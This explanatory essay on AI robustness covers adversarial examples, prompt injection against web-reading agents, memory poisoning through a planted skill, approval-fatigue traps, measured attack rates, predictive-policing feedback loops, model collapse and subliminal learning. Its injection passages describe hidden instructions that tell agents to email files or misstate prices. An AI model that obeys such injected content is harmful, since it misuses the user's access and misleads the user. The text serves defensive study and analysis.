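*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that models are vulnerable because they learn "non-robust features". These patterns help to predict the right answer, but people can't recognise them and a small change to the input can reverse them. In one experiment, the researchers altered images slightly so that a model would assign them to the wrong category, then labelled them with that category. The labels looked wrong to a person, but a new model trained on these images could still classify ordinary ones well. The alterations must therefore have contained information that was useful beyond the original model.

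If this is right, a model fooled by an adversarial example is relying on a pattern that really does predict the labels in its data, as the pneumonia model did with hospitals. This would also help explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy, since the model has to give up useful information.

Three papers raise objections. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these patterns are, because if they were as useful as ordinary features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no such patterns and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of parameters.

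The last distinction matters for defence because a second model with different parameters might catch an attack on one model's blind spot, but would be less likely to help if both had learned the same fragile pattern. Nie and colleagues' images worked on ten commercial models, which suggests that at least some weaknesses are widely shared.

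## How can the content an AI agent reads redirect it?

A page of text may contain instructions, so, unlike an altered image, it can redirect a model that reads it correctly. This matters most for agents, which can act on what they read.

### From a web page to an action

Language models have no separate channel for instructions, so developers can only add labels to show where the user's question ends and a web page begins. The labels are also tokens, part of what *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) calls "one undifferentiated sequence". Training makes a model more likely to follow some parts of its input than others, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

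Other software can avoid this problem. A database, for example, can receive a command and the data for it separately, so it never runs the data as a command. But a language model has to process the meaning of a page to summarise it, including any instructions on the page. Some tasks also require it to follow instructions in a document, such as when a user asks an agent to install a program using the guide on the program's website.

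In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested what reaches a model by publishing a fake council page about bin collections. The page listed a subscription at £52 and contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them invisible to ordinary visitors. One instruction was to email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address, and another was to tell the user that the subscription was free.

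Before a model receives a page, a program often extracts the text. The programs Saxton tried ignored the styling that hides text from people, such as white letters on a white background, so four of the six instructions reached the model in the same plain text as the collection days. The programs left out the other two, which were in a comment in the page's code and in an image description.

Suppose the model follows the instruction about the files. It can't send an email itself, so it writes requests for the tools that read files and send messages. The program that runs the agent carries out these requests from the user's account and returns the results to the model as text. The requests are valid, and the program has no record of whether the user's question or the web page led to them. The model then answers the question about the bins, and the user may never notice the email. Security researchers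 call this a confused deputy attack because an attacker without access to the files causes a program that has access to misuse it.

### Six kinds of trap

Hidden commands are only one way to redirect an agent. *AI Agent Traps*, published in March 2026 by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives a broader classification. It defines a trap as content designed to misdirect or exploit an AI agent, and sorts traps by the part of the agent's work they affect.

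| Class | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Content injection** | Perception | A page contains commands that people can't see |
| **Semantic manipulation** | Reasoning | A seller fills a page with authoritative-sounding praise, which tilts the agent's summary |
| **Cognitive state** | Memory and learning | Someone adds false statements to a document store that the agent searches |
| **Behavioural control** | Action | An email makes the agent send private data to an attacker |
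| **Systemic** | Many agents at once | A fake news story makes trading agents all sell together |
| **Human-in-the-loop** | The person supervising | The agent produces harmless-looking technical summaries that a tired reviewer approves |

The evidence is strongest for content injection and behavioural control. Franklin and colleagues cite a test on 280 web pages in which hidden instructions changed AI-written summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. In another test, simple injections got agents to start following the attacker's instructions in up to 86% of scenarios, but they completed the attacker's whole task much less often. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of success.

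Semantic manipulation is harder to filter because the page contains no commands. A filter can look for instructions to an AI system, but praise for a product looks much the same whether the writer is trying to influence people or machines.

The Decoder quotes Franklin as saying that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. But the paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical, and much of its evidence about systemic traps comes from financial markets, fake traffic data and simulations. It cites the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when one large automated sell order set off a chain of rapid trades between algorithms. The crash makes a similar failure among AI agents plausible, but nobody had set a trap for the trading algorithms, and none of them was a language model.

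### What websites contain now

Laboratory tests can't show whether anyone uses these methods on real websites. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. After reviewing the matches to remove false alarms, they had 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages.

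The Common Crawl part contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed 80.6% of these injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had supplied to a platform, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. A single operator can put the same text on thousands of pages, and all the operators' injections came from only 179 hosts (roughly, websites).

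The table covers all 15,387 injections. The numbers add up to more than that because one injection can have several aims.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve a reputation, for example by promoting a product | 1,521 | 139 |
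| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these operators are acting defensively, like the illustrator in the earlier example who added hidden text to keep AI companies away from her work. Bot detection can also be defensive. An application form might ask any AI system that fills it in to include a particular phrase, so that the employer can spot automated applications. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but an operator who makes a data-collecting program output random numbers may also be trying to protect the site.

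#### Do models follow them?

Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the injections to 13 models and asked them to summarize each page. They supplied every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The formats included a snapshot, which describes the page as a browser displays it, HTML, which is the page's code, and the raw response, which also includes technical information from the server.

| Format | Model followed the injection | Model failed with an error |
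|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the most vulnerable and followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models. Plain text seems riskier because it removes the signs that a sentence was hidden. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to human visitors, and a model that receives the page's structure can often find evidence of this.

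HTML and raw responses appeared safe partly because models failed on long inputs. The snapshots are better evidence that structure helps, since few of those runs failed and the models still followed only 1.1% of the injections. The plain-text figure may also be too low, because extracting the text removes comments and server information, so some injections may never have reached the model.

In six runs, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German, so a warning doesn't prove that the model resisted. The experiment tested only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent with access to email or money would take a harmful action.

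#### Why the count is too low

A search for known phrases misses injections that use unusual wording, are disguised, appear inside images or are written in most other languages. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages that require a login. A website can also show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and send Common Crawl a harmless page.

Keyword search also produces false alarms, since it can't distinguish an injection from an article about injections. About half of the 31,206 original matches were false alarms. Reviewing the matches removed these but couldn't recover injections the search had missed, so the result is a minimum. It also provides almost no evidence about semantic manipulation, because a page that calls drug D safe to take with alcohol contains no suspicious phrase to search for.

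Google did a similar search of Common Crawl and checked the matches with its Gemini model, then with human reviewers. It found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were unsophisticated, and many looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

Google did not publish the number of injections behind this 32% increase. Its malicious category consists of attempts to steal data or destroy files. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, the closest categories (data theft and harmful computer commands) contained only 170 injections, about 1% of the total. If Google's category was also small, the increase could mean dozens of new cases rather than thousands. It is still worth watching, because Google repeated the same search on several snapshots, whereas Khodayari and colleagues counted injections in only one.

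Security companies have also found attempts at fraud. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, aimed at agents that can make payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. The pages alone don't show that any agent paid.

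### How one reading can have a lasting effect

If an agent has memory, a page can keep influencing it after the conversation ends. The "Summarize with AI" buttons were designed to do this. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports Forcepoint's warning that an agent could store hidden text from a web page as a fact and rely on it weeks later in an unrelated task.

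Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027), in *MEMORY Wins All*, a study from August 2026 written for a conference the following year, tested a less obvious method. The study used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. The user asks it to summarise popular social media posts every day, and the agent saves some of what it reads. If $M_{r-1}$ is the agent's memory before round $r$ and $F_r$ is the new set of posts and comments, the memory afterwards is

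$$M_r = M_{r-1} \cup \text{Curate}(F_r)$$

$\text{Curate}$ selects the items to keep, and $\cup$ adds them to what the agent already has. The formula never removes old items, so a comment the agent keeps can affect an answer months later.

The attacker posts comments that express an opinion on a chosen subject but contain no instructions. The attacker also publishes a skill, which is an add-on that tells the agent how to summarise social media. The skill contains no opinion, but once the user installs it, its rules make the agent save the attacker's comments. A filter that checks the comments finds ordinary opinions, and a scanner that checks the skill finds ordinary rules for summarising.

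Seo and colleagues used 7,000 comments in a simulated social network. In two of the four tasks, six smaller models' answers matched the attacker's opinion at least 96% of the time, and GPT-5.5's matched it 91% of the time. The bias also appeared in the other two tasks. The skill passed all eight scanners the team tried and the checks of the marketplace where OpenClaw users find skills.

These high rates apply only to users who have installed the attacker's skill. Posting comments alone would not give an attacker this much control. But Seo and colleagues note that biased comments could also enter an agent's memory naturally if they dominate a discussion that the agent summarises. The agent could then pick up a one-sided view from people who were only arguing with each other.

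The team also built a defence that checks items before the agent saves them. It caught 82.1% of the planted items and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. If an agent tried to save 1,000 items, ten of them planted, the defence would catch about eight of the ten, miss about two, and flag about 55 harmless items. A user who had to review 63 warnings to find eight real problems might soon stop reading them.

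### Content that misleads by accident

An agent can also go wrong because of text that nobody wrote to influence an AI system. The jokes about glue and rocks that reached Google's summaries were meant for people. Google's search of the web also found jokes aimed at machines, such as an invisible instruction to write like a bird. Those jokes are deliberate but mostly harmless interference, as are notes from website owners who want AI summaries to remind readers to check the facts.

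Security tutorials are a clearer example of accidental instructions. They quote prompt injections to explain them, and Google found that most of its initial matches were such educational material. An agent that opens a tutorial receives the same words as one that opens a malicious page. The surrounding explanation should help the agent tell the two pages apart, but a program that retrieves only a short passage may omit that explanation. Neither web search measured how often models follow quoted instructions.

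Outdated manuals could cause similar trouble, though public reports of this are harder to find. Suppose a company's agent looks up how to reset a server and finds a guide to the previous version. The steps were correct when written, and the guide is meant to be followed, but one step now deletes data. Neither a filter for malicious text nor a rule about trusting only internal documents would prevent this. The company would have to remove old guides or mark which version each one covers.

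Even the mood of a text can affect an agent. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI shopping agents read distressing stories about trauma before choosing groceries on a budget. The agents made less healthy choices after reading the stories, with large effects across several models. A person who writes about a traumatic experience has no reason to expect that it could change what an AI agent buys.

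Public descriptions of a chatbot can also shape its behaviour when it searches for information about itself. Franklin and colleagues say this arguably contributed to Grok's strange statements about its identity in July 2025. xAI blamed the statements on old instructions. Both could have played a part, but Franklin and colleagues offer no experiment that separates their effects.

### How well the defences work

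#### Separating instructions from data

Developers can label retrieved text as data and train the model not to follow instructions in it. They can also remove text that a human visitor wouldn't see, which would catch many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. But attackers can make their instructions visible, and this filter would also remove useful hidden text, such as image descriptions for blind users.

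Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent every attack. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that use forged data instead of instructions. Three real products, including Claude in Chrome, incorrectly treated text on a web page as trustworthy information about that page, which let an attacker control what they clicked. Separation also does not protect against false claims, whether they come from the shop that sells drug D or from the Pravda network.

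#### Restricting what the agent can do

Forcepoint's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, consider a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, but a much more valuable target if it can send emails, run commands or make payments. Anthropic makes a similar point about browser agents, which encounter untrusted text in every page and advertisement and can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

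Restrictions work even when the model doesn't recognise an attack. To steal data, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private information and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. For example, the agent in Saxton's test could read the page about bins without access to the user's files. If a task needs both the page and the files, a developer can give each to a separate agent and limit what one can pass to the other.

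Restricting the agent's abilities makes it less useful. People want an assistant that can read an email from a hotel, check their calendar and send a reply, which requires all three abilities.

#### Asking the user

An agent can ask for approval before it pays for something or deletes a file. This works best when the requests are rare and easy to understand. If an agent asks about every step, people will approve many of the requests without thinking, and Franklin and colleagues expect attackers to exploit this "approval fatigue".

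Developers can replace some of these requests with automatic checks. But *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that attacks on one such system succeeded 0.00% of the time in a commissioned test and roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small test by an independent researcher. A fixed set of attacks can show that a system resists those attacks, but a real attacker can keep looking for one that works.

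#### Training the model

Developers also train models to resist injections. OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The table gives the developers' results. VentureBeat reported those for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported those for Claude Opus 5. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and those for GPT-6 Sol are from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

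| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
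| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% |

These tests used different attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. The clearest sign of progress within a single test comes from Gray Swan's, where the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

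Against Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. A company that looked only at the single-attempt result would therefore have badly underestimated a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. The actual figure was lower, so the attempts weren't independent, perhaps because the model consistently resisted some of the attacks.

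Indirect attacks remain much harder to stop than direct ones, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-6 Sol failed against about 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones. This is probably because an agent needs the content of web pages and emails to do its job, so it can't ignore everything in them.

The tests behind these percentages use attacks chosen to be difficult, so the results are a better guide to what could happen to someone whom a skilled attacker has targeted. They do not measure the chance that an ordinary user will suffer an attack. Most web pages contain no injection, and most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were crude.

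Outside tests are less reassuring than the developers' best results. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells security services and benefits from finding weaknesses, just as developers benefit from reporting low attack success rates. Its results still matter because long tasks give an agent more text to read and more chances to make a mistake.

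According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A company whose agent handles money or private files should therefore assume that some attack will eventually work, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. The drug D chatbot can only answer questions, so the company behind it has a different problem. It could let the chatbot search only official medicine databases, which would keep out the shop's page and the joke on the forum, but it would still have to check those databases for mistakes.

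## What happens when a system learns from its own effects?

In a feedback loop, a system's own outputs change the data it later learns from. This can happen without an attacker or a misleading web page. The best-known example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records list 11 incidents in district A and 10 in district B. Each day a program sends the only patrol to the district with more records, and the police record only the crimes the patrol finds. If the patrol finds one crime a day, A has 111 recorded incidents after 100 days while B still has 10. The gap grows for as long as the program runs. The forecasts look accurate because the program predicts crime in A every day and the patrol finds it there.

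### Simulated patrols

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this effect using drug records from Oakland, California. They estimated where drug use happened by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

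They then gave the police records to an algorithm from PredPol, one of the largest companies selling such software. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. It would still have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. The simulated patrols did not yet affect the records, so the existing bias in them was enough to produce this disparity.

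To simulate a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the records. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation doesn't show how strong the loop would be in practice. Another possible weakness is that the survey estimates placed drug use where people live, though people may buy or use drugs elsewhere. HRDAG, a human rights research group, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop doesn't depend on those estimates, because even representative records become unrepresentative once targeted patrols add to them.

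*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a mathematical model in which an urn contains a red ball for every recorded incident in district A and a black ball for every one in district B. Each day the program draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour. The program therefore allocates patrols in proportion to recorded incidents, which is less extreme than always choosing the district with more incidents on record.

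If the districts have equal crime, A's share of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the starting records, rather than converging to an even split. With 11 red balls and 10 black ones, the share averages 52% over many runs, but a single run can easily end anywhere from about 32% to 73%.

A small real difference in crime makes the outcome more extreme. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B, almost all patrols eventually go to B. If patrols were assigned in proportion to crime, B would get only 52% of them.

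Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally in this example, Ensign and colleagues' model assigns B about 54% of patrols. This share is close to the correct one, but the calculation assumes that residents of both districts report crime at the true rate.

The team also proposed a correction, which is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit the district. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, the program ignores 90% of the incidents they find there and 10% of those they find in B. With an equal chance $\lambda$ of finding a crime in each district, the expected number of new records per day is then the same:

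$$\underbrace{0.9 \times \lambda \times 0.1}_{\text{A}} = \underbrace{0.1 \times \lambda \times 0.9}_{\text{B}}$$

In simulations with Oakland data, the uncorrected urn sent every patrol to the area with the most drug crime, which should have received 56.7% of them. With the correction, that area received about the right share. The correction also worked with PredPol's algorithm, although the forecasts remained noisy. But it discards 82% of the discovered incidents in the example above, and it may fail if officers don't find crime at the true rate in each place.

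### Evidence from real deployments

Drug arrests are unusually likely to create a feedback loop. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, points out that police have more discretion over victimless crimes such as drug offences. However, most departments that use predictive policing rely on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary, according to *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018).

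Brantingham and colleagues analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions from 2011 to 2013. Officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol. An algorithm chose the areas on randomly selected days, and a human analyst chose them on the others. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's areas as inside the analysts', but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

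This is good evidence that the algorithm did not quickly make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. It doesn't show that arrests were unbiased on either kind of day, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. The trial was also a poor test for a feedback loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) note that it didn't examine where patrols became concentrated after long use. The same divisions also used both kinds of map, so distorted records could have affected both without creating a difference between them.

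Using reported crime doesn't remove bias if some communities report less of the crime they experience. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which the models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims rarely went to the police, regardless of how much crime there actually was.

Their own 300-day simulation of Baltimore compared predictive policing with the older practice of sending patrols to places with many past crimes. Both produced loops. Predictive policing was on average more accurate and less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it could become worse over a longer period. In some versions, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. A loop can therefore amplify whatever pattern is in the records, and a city can't assume that results from Oakland apply to it.

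Patrols may also prevent crime, which would reduce later records in the places they visit and weaken the loop, but the size of this effect is uncertain. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that an early study of the Los Angeles trial found a modest reduction in crime, but several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

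### When a prediction changes the outcome

Predictions that direct police patrols change which crimes enter the records, while other predictions change what people do. Google Flu Trends, for example, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, overestimated the number of cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac note that many people blame Google's own search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related searches to people who did not have flu.

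Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such cases. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In ordinary training the data come from a fixed distribution, but here the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the model in use. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

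$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. A model is stable if retraining on the data it brings about produces the same model again:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers would default at the interest rate it offers people it considers risk-free. The bank charges more when it predicts more defaults, and each percentage point of predicted defaults raises the rate enough to make another 0.5% of borrowers default. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, both numbers approach 20%, where the prediction is correct and retraining no longer changes it. The model would then pass an accuracy test, even though the bank's higher interest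 rates cause half of the defaults.

If each point of predicted risk instead caused a full point of extra defaults, retraining would raise the prediction by ten points every time until it reached 100%. Whether retraining settles down therefore depends on how strongly the predictions affect people. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

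Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can shift when the parameters change, $\gamma$ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Retraining converges if the loss is smooth with one clear minimum and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions is missing, it can fail to converge. The losses of large neural networks generally don't have one clear minimum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a chatbot will converge.

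If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers crowd onto it, and if the app predicts a jam, they stay away. An app that retrained every night on that day's traffic could alternate between the two predictions forever. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a wider range of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. The traffic app would then tend to predict something between a clear road and a jam, because its data would include days of both kinds.

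A stable model can still perform badly. Perdomo and colleagues show that it will be close to the model with the lowest performative risk if predictions only weakly affect the data and the loss meets certain conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which stable models are arbitrarily far from the best one, including an example in which retraining leads to the model with the highest risk.

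The model with the lowest performative risk may not be good for the people it makes predictions about, because a model can also reduce its errors by making people easier to predict. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, predictions influence the flip of a biased coin. The model with the lowest risk exaggerates the coin's bias because this makes the coin land on the same side more often.

#### People who adapt to a score

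People also change their behaviour to get a better score. Researchers call this strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a kind of performative prediction. In their simulation of a bank, applicants can change some facts about themselves, such as how many credit lines they have open, but not others, such as their age. They change a fact more if it strongly affects their score and is easy to change.

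In this kind of model, applicants look safer on paper but are as likely to default as before. The bank's model becomes less accurate, the bank retrains it, and applicants adapt to the new version. If the facts are hard enough to change, the theorem implies that this process settles down. In real life, some changes also help the bank. Someone who pays off a debt to improve a credit score may become less likely to default, whereas someone who closes an unused account probably doesn't.

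### Models trained on the output of models

Generative models create a more direct loop because their output has the same form as their training data. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety that occurs when each new model learns from the output of earlier ones.

The simplest example uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Someone draws 100 numbers from it, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. The standard fit measures the spread of the numbers around their own average, which is always slightly smaller than their spread around the true average. With $n$ numbers in each round, the expected variance after $t$ rounds is

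$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

For $n = 100$, each round multiplies the average variance by 0.99, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds. A typical run loses more, because a few runs with a large variance raise the average. In half of all runs, less than about 13% is left.

Rare information disappears first. If one sentence in 1,000 warns against mixing drug D with alcohol, a random sample of 100 sentences has about a 90% chance of not including the warning. If a model only reproduced sentences from a sample without the warning, its output would never include it.

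*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists two other sources of error that build up in the same way. A model may be too simple for the data, as when a single bell curve represents data with two peaks, and the training method may not find the best model.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, made model collapse widely known. Early studies of collapse mostly assumed that each round of synthetic data replaces the earlier data. On the web, however, old pages usually remain when new ones appear.

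In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this difference. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, and each model wrote new stories to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse, and one produced phrases such as "Grandma's possibilitant". When the team kept all the earlier stories and added the new ones, performance stayed the same or improved. Models still got worse when they trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories, so the amount of data does not fully explain the result.

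They also analysed a simple linear model, in which the reason is easier to see. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error. If data accumulate, round $i$ adds at most $1/i^2$ as much, because its synthetic data are a shrinking share of the whole. After 100 rounds, the total error is 100 units with replacement and at most about 1.6 with accumulation. A model that generated pictures of faces slowly got worse even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

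*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean that errors keep growing, while *Strong Model Collapse* means that a model does worse than it would have with only real data. An error that rises from 1 to 1.6 and stays there is a collapse only in the second sense. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that when data accumulate, the share of real data can fall towards zero without the error growing forever. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some models collapse severely even if all the old data remain.

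The main practical danger therefore arises where synthetic data replace real data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) studied this with medical text, training each of five generations of models on reports written by the one before. Variety and reliability both declined. A hospital could create the same loop by accident if it let a model write its reports, then trained the next model only on recent ones.

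### How much of the web is AI text?

How far this applies to models trained on the web depends partly on how much AI text the web contains. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. It combined two AI detectors and corrected for their errors, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used one detector on 490,000 English pages. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) counted whole websites made up mostly of AI text.

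| Study | Sample | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Over a third |
| *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* | Random websites, 2020–2025 | 4.3% |
| *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* | Websites in Bing search results | About 10% |

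The difference between 24% and 10% probably comes from what each study counted as AI text and from the correction for the detector's errors. Pew's focus on English does not explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Pew's figure for recent pages is also less certain than it looks, because Pew could find a publication date for only 10% to 15% of pages.

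The trend is clearer than the exact level. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. AI text was most common on websites, such as those of small businesses, that have few links from important sites. It reached 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, compared with 11.6% in the most connected. A developer who gives extra weight to well-known websites will therefore collect less AI text.

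These figures don't mean that models are about to collapse. Human writing from before 2022 is still available, and people choose and edit much of the AI text they publish, whereas most experiments use random samples. But a developer who updates a model using only recent pages trains it on a much higher share of AI text and comes closer to replacing the old data.

Search may expose users to more AI text than training does. The websites in Bing's results were more than twice as likely as the random ones to consist mostly of AI text, though this is partly because some of the random sites dated from before ChatGPT. A feedback loop can also keep a false statement in circulation without making the writing worse, as happened with Google's advice about glue on pizza.

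### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers.
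2. They removed every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The student often named the teacher's animal. Anyone reading the training data would have seen only numbers, so a filter for mentions of cats would not have removed any of it.

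The likely explanation is that the instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. If the student started with the same parameters as the teacher, training it to imitate the teacher's numbers can also make it favour cats. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect disappeared when training ignored the numbers where the teacher's and student's predictions differed. Related preferences can change too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colours and found groups of colours that affected one another.

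Xie and Hu report that Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and student came from different original models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as most consistent within one model, but reports that Draganov and colleagues produced it between models by using questions on a wide range of subjects.

Whether the student picks up the teacher's preference also depends on the fine-tuning method. Many developers use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose maximum size is set by a number called the rank. With a teacher that favored wolves, Nief and colleagues found that the student mentioned wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all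 the parameters.

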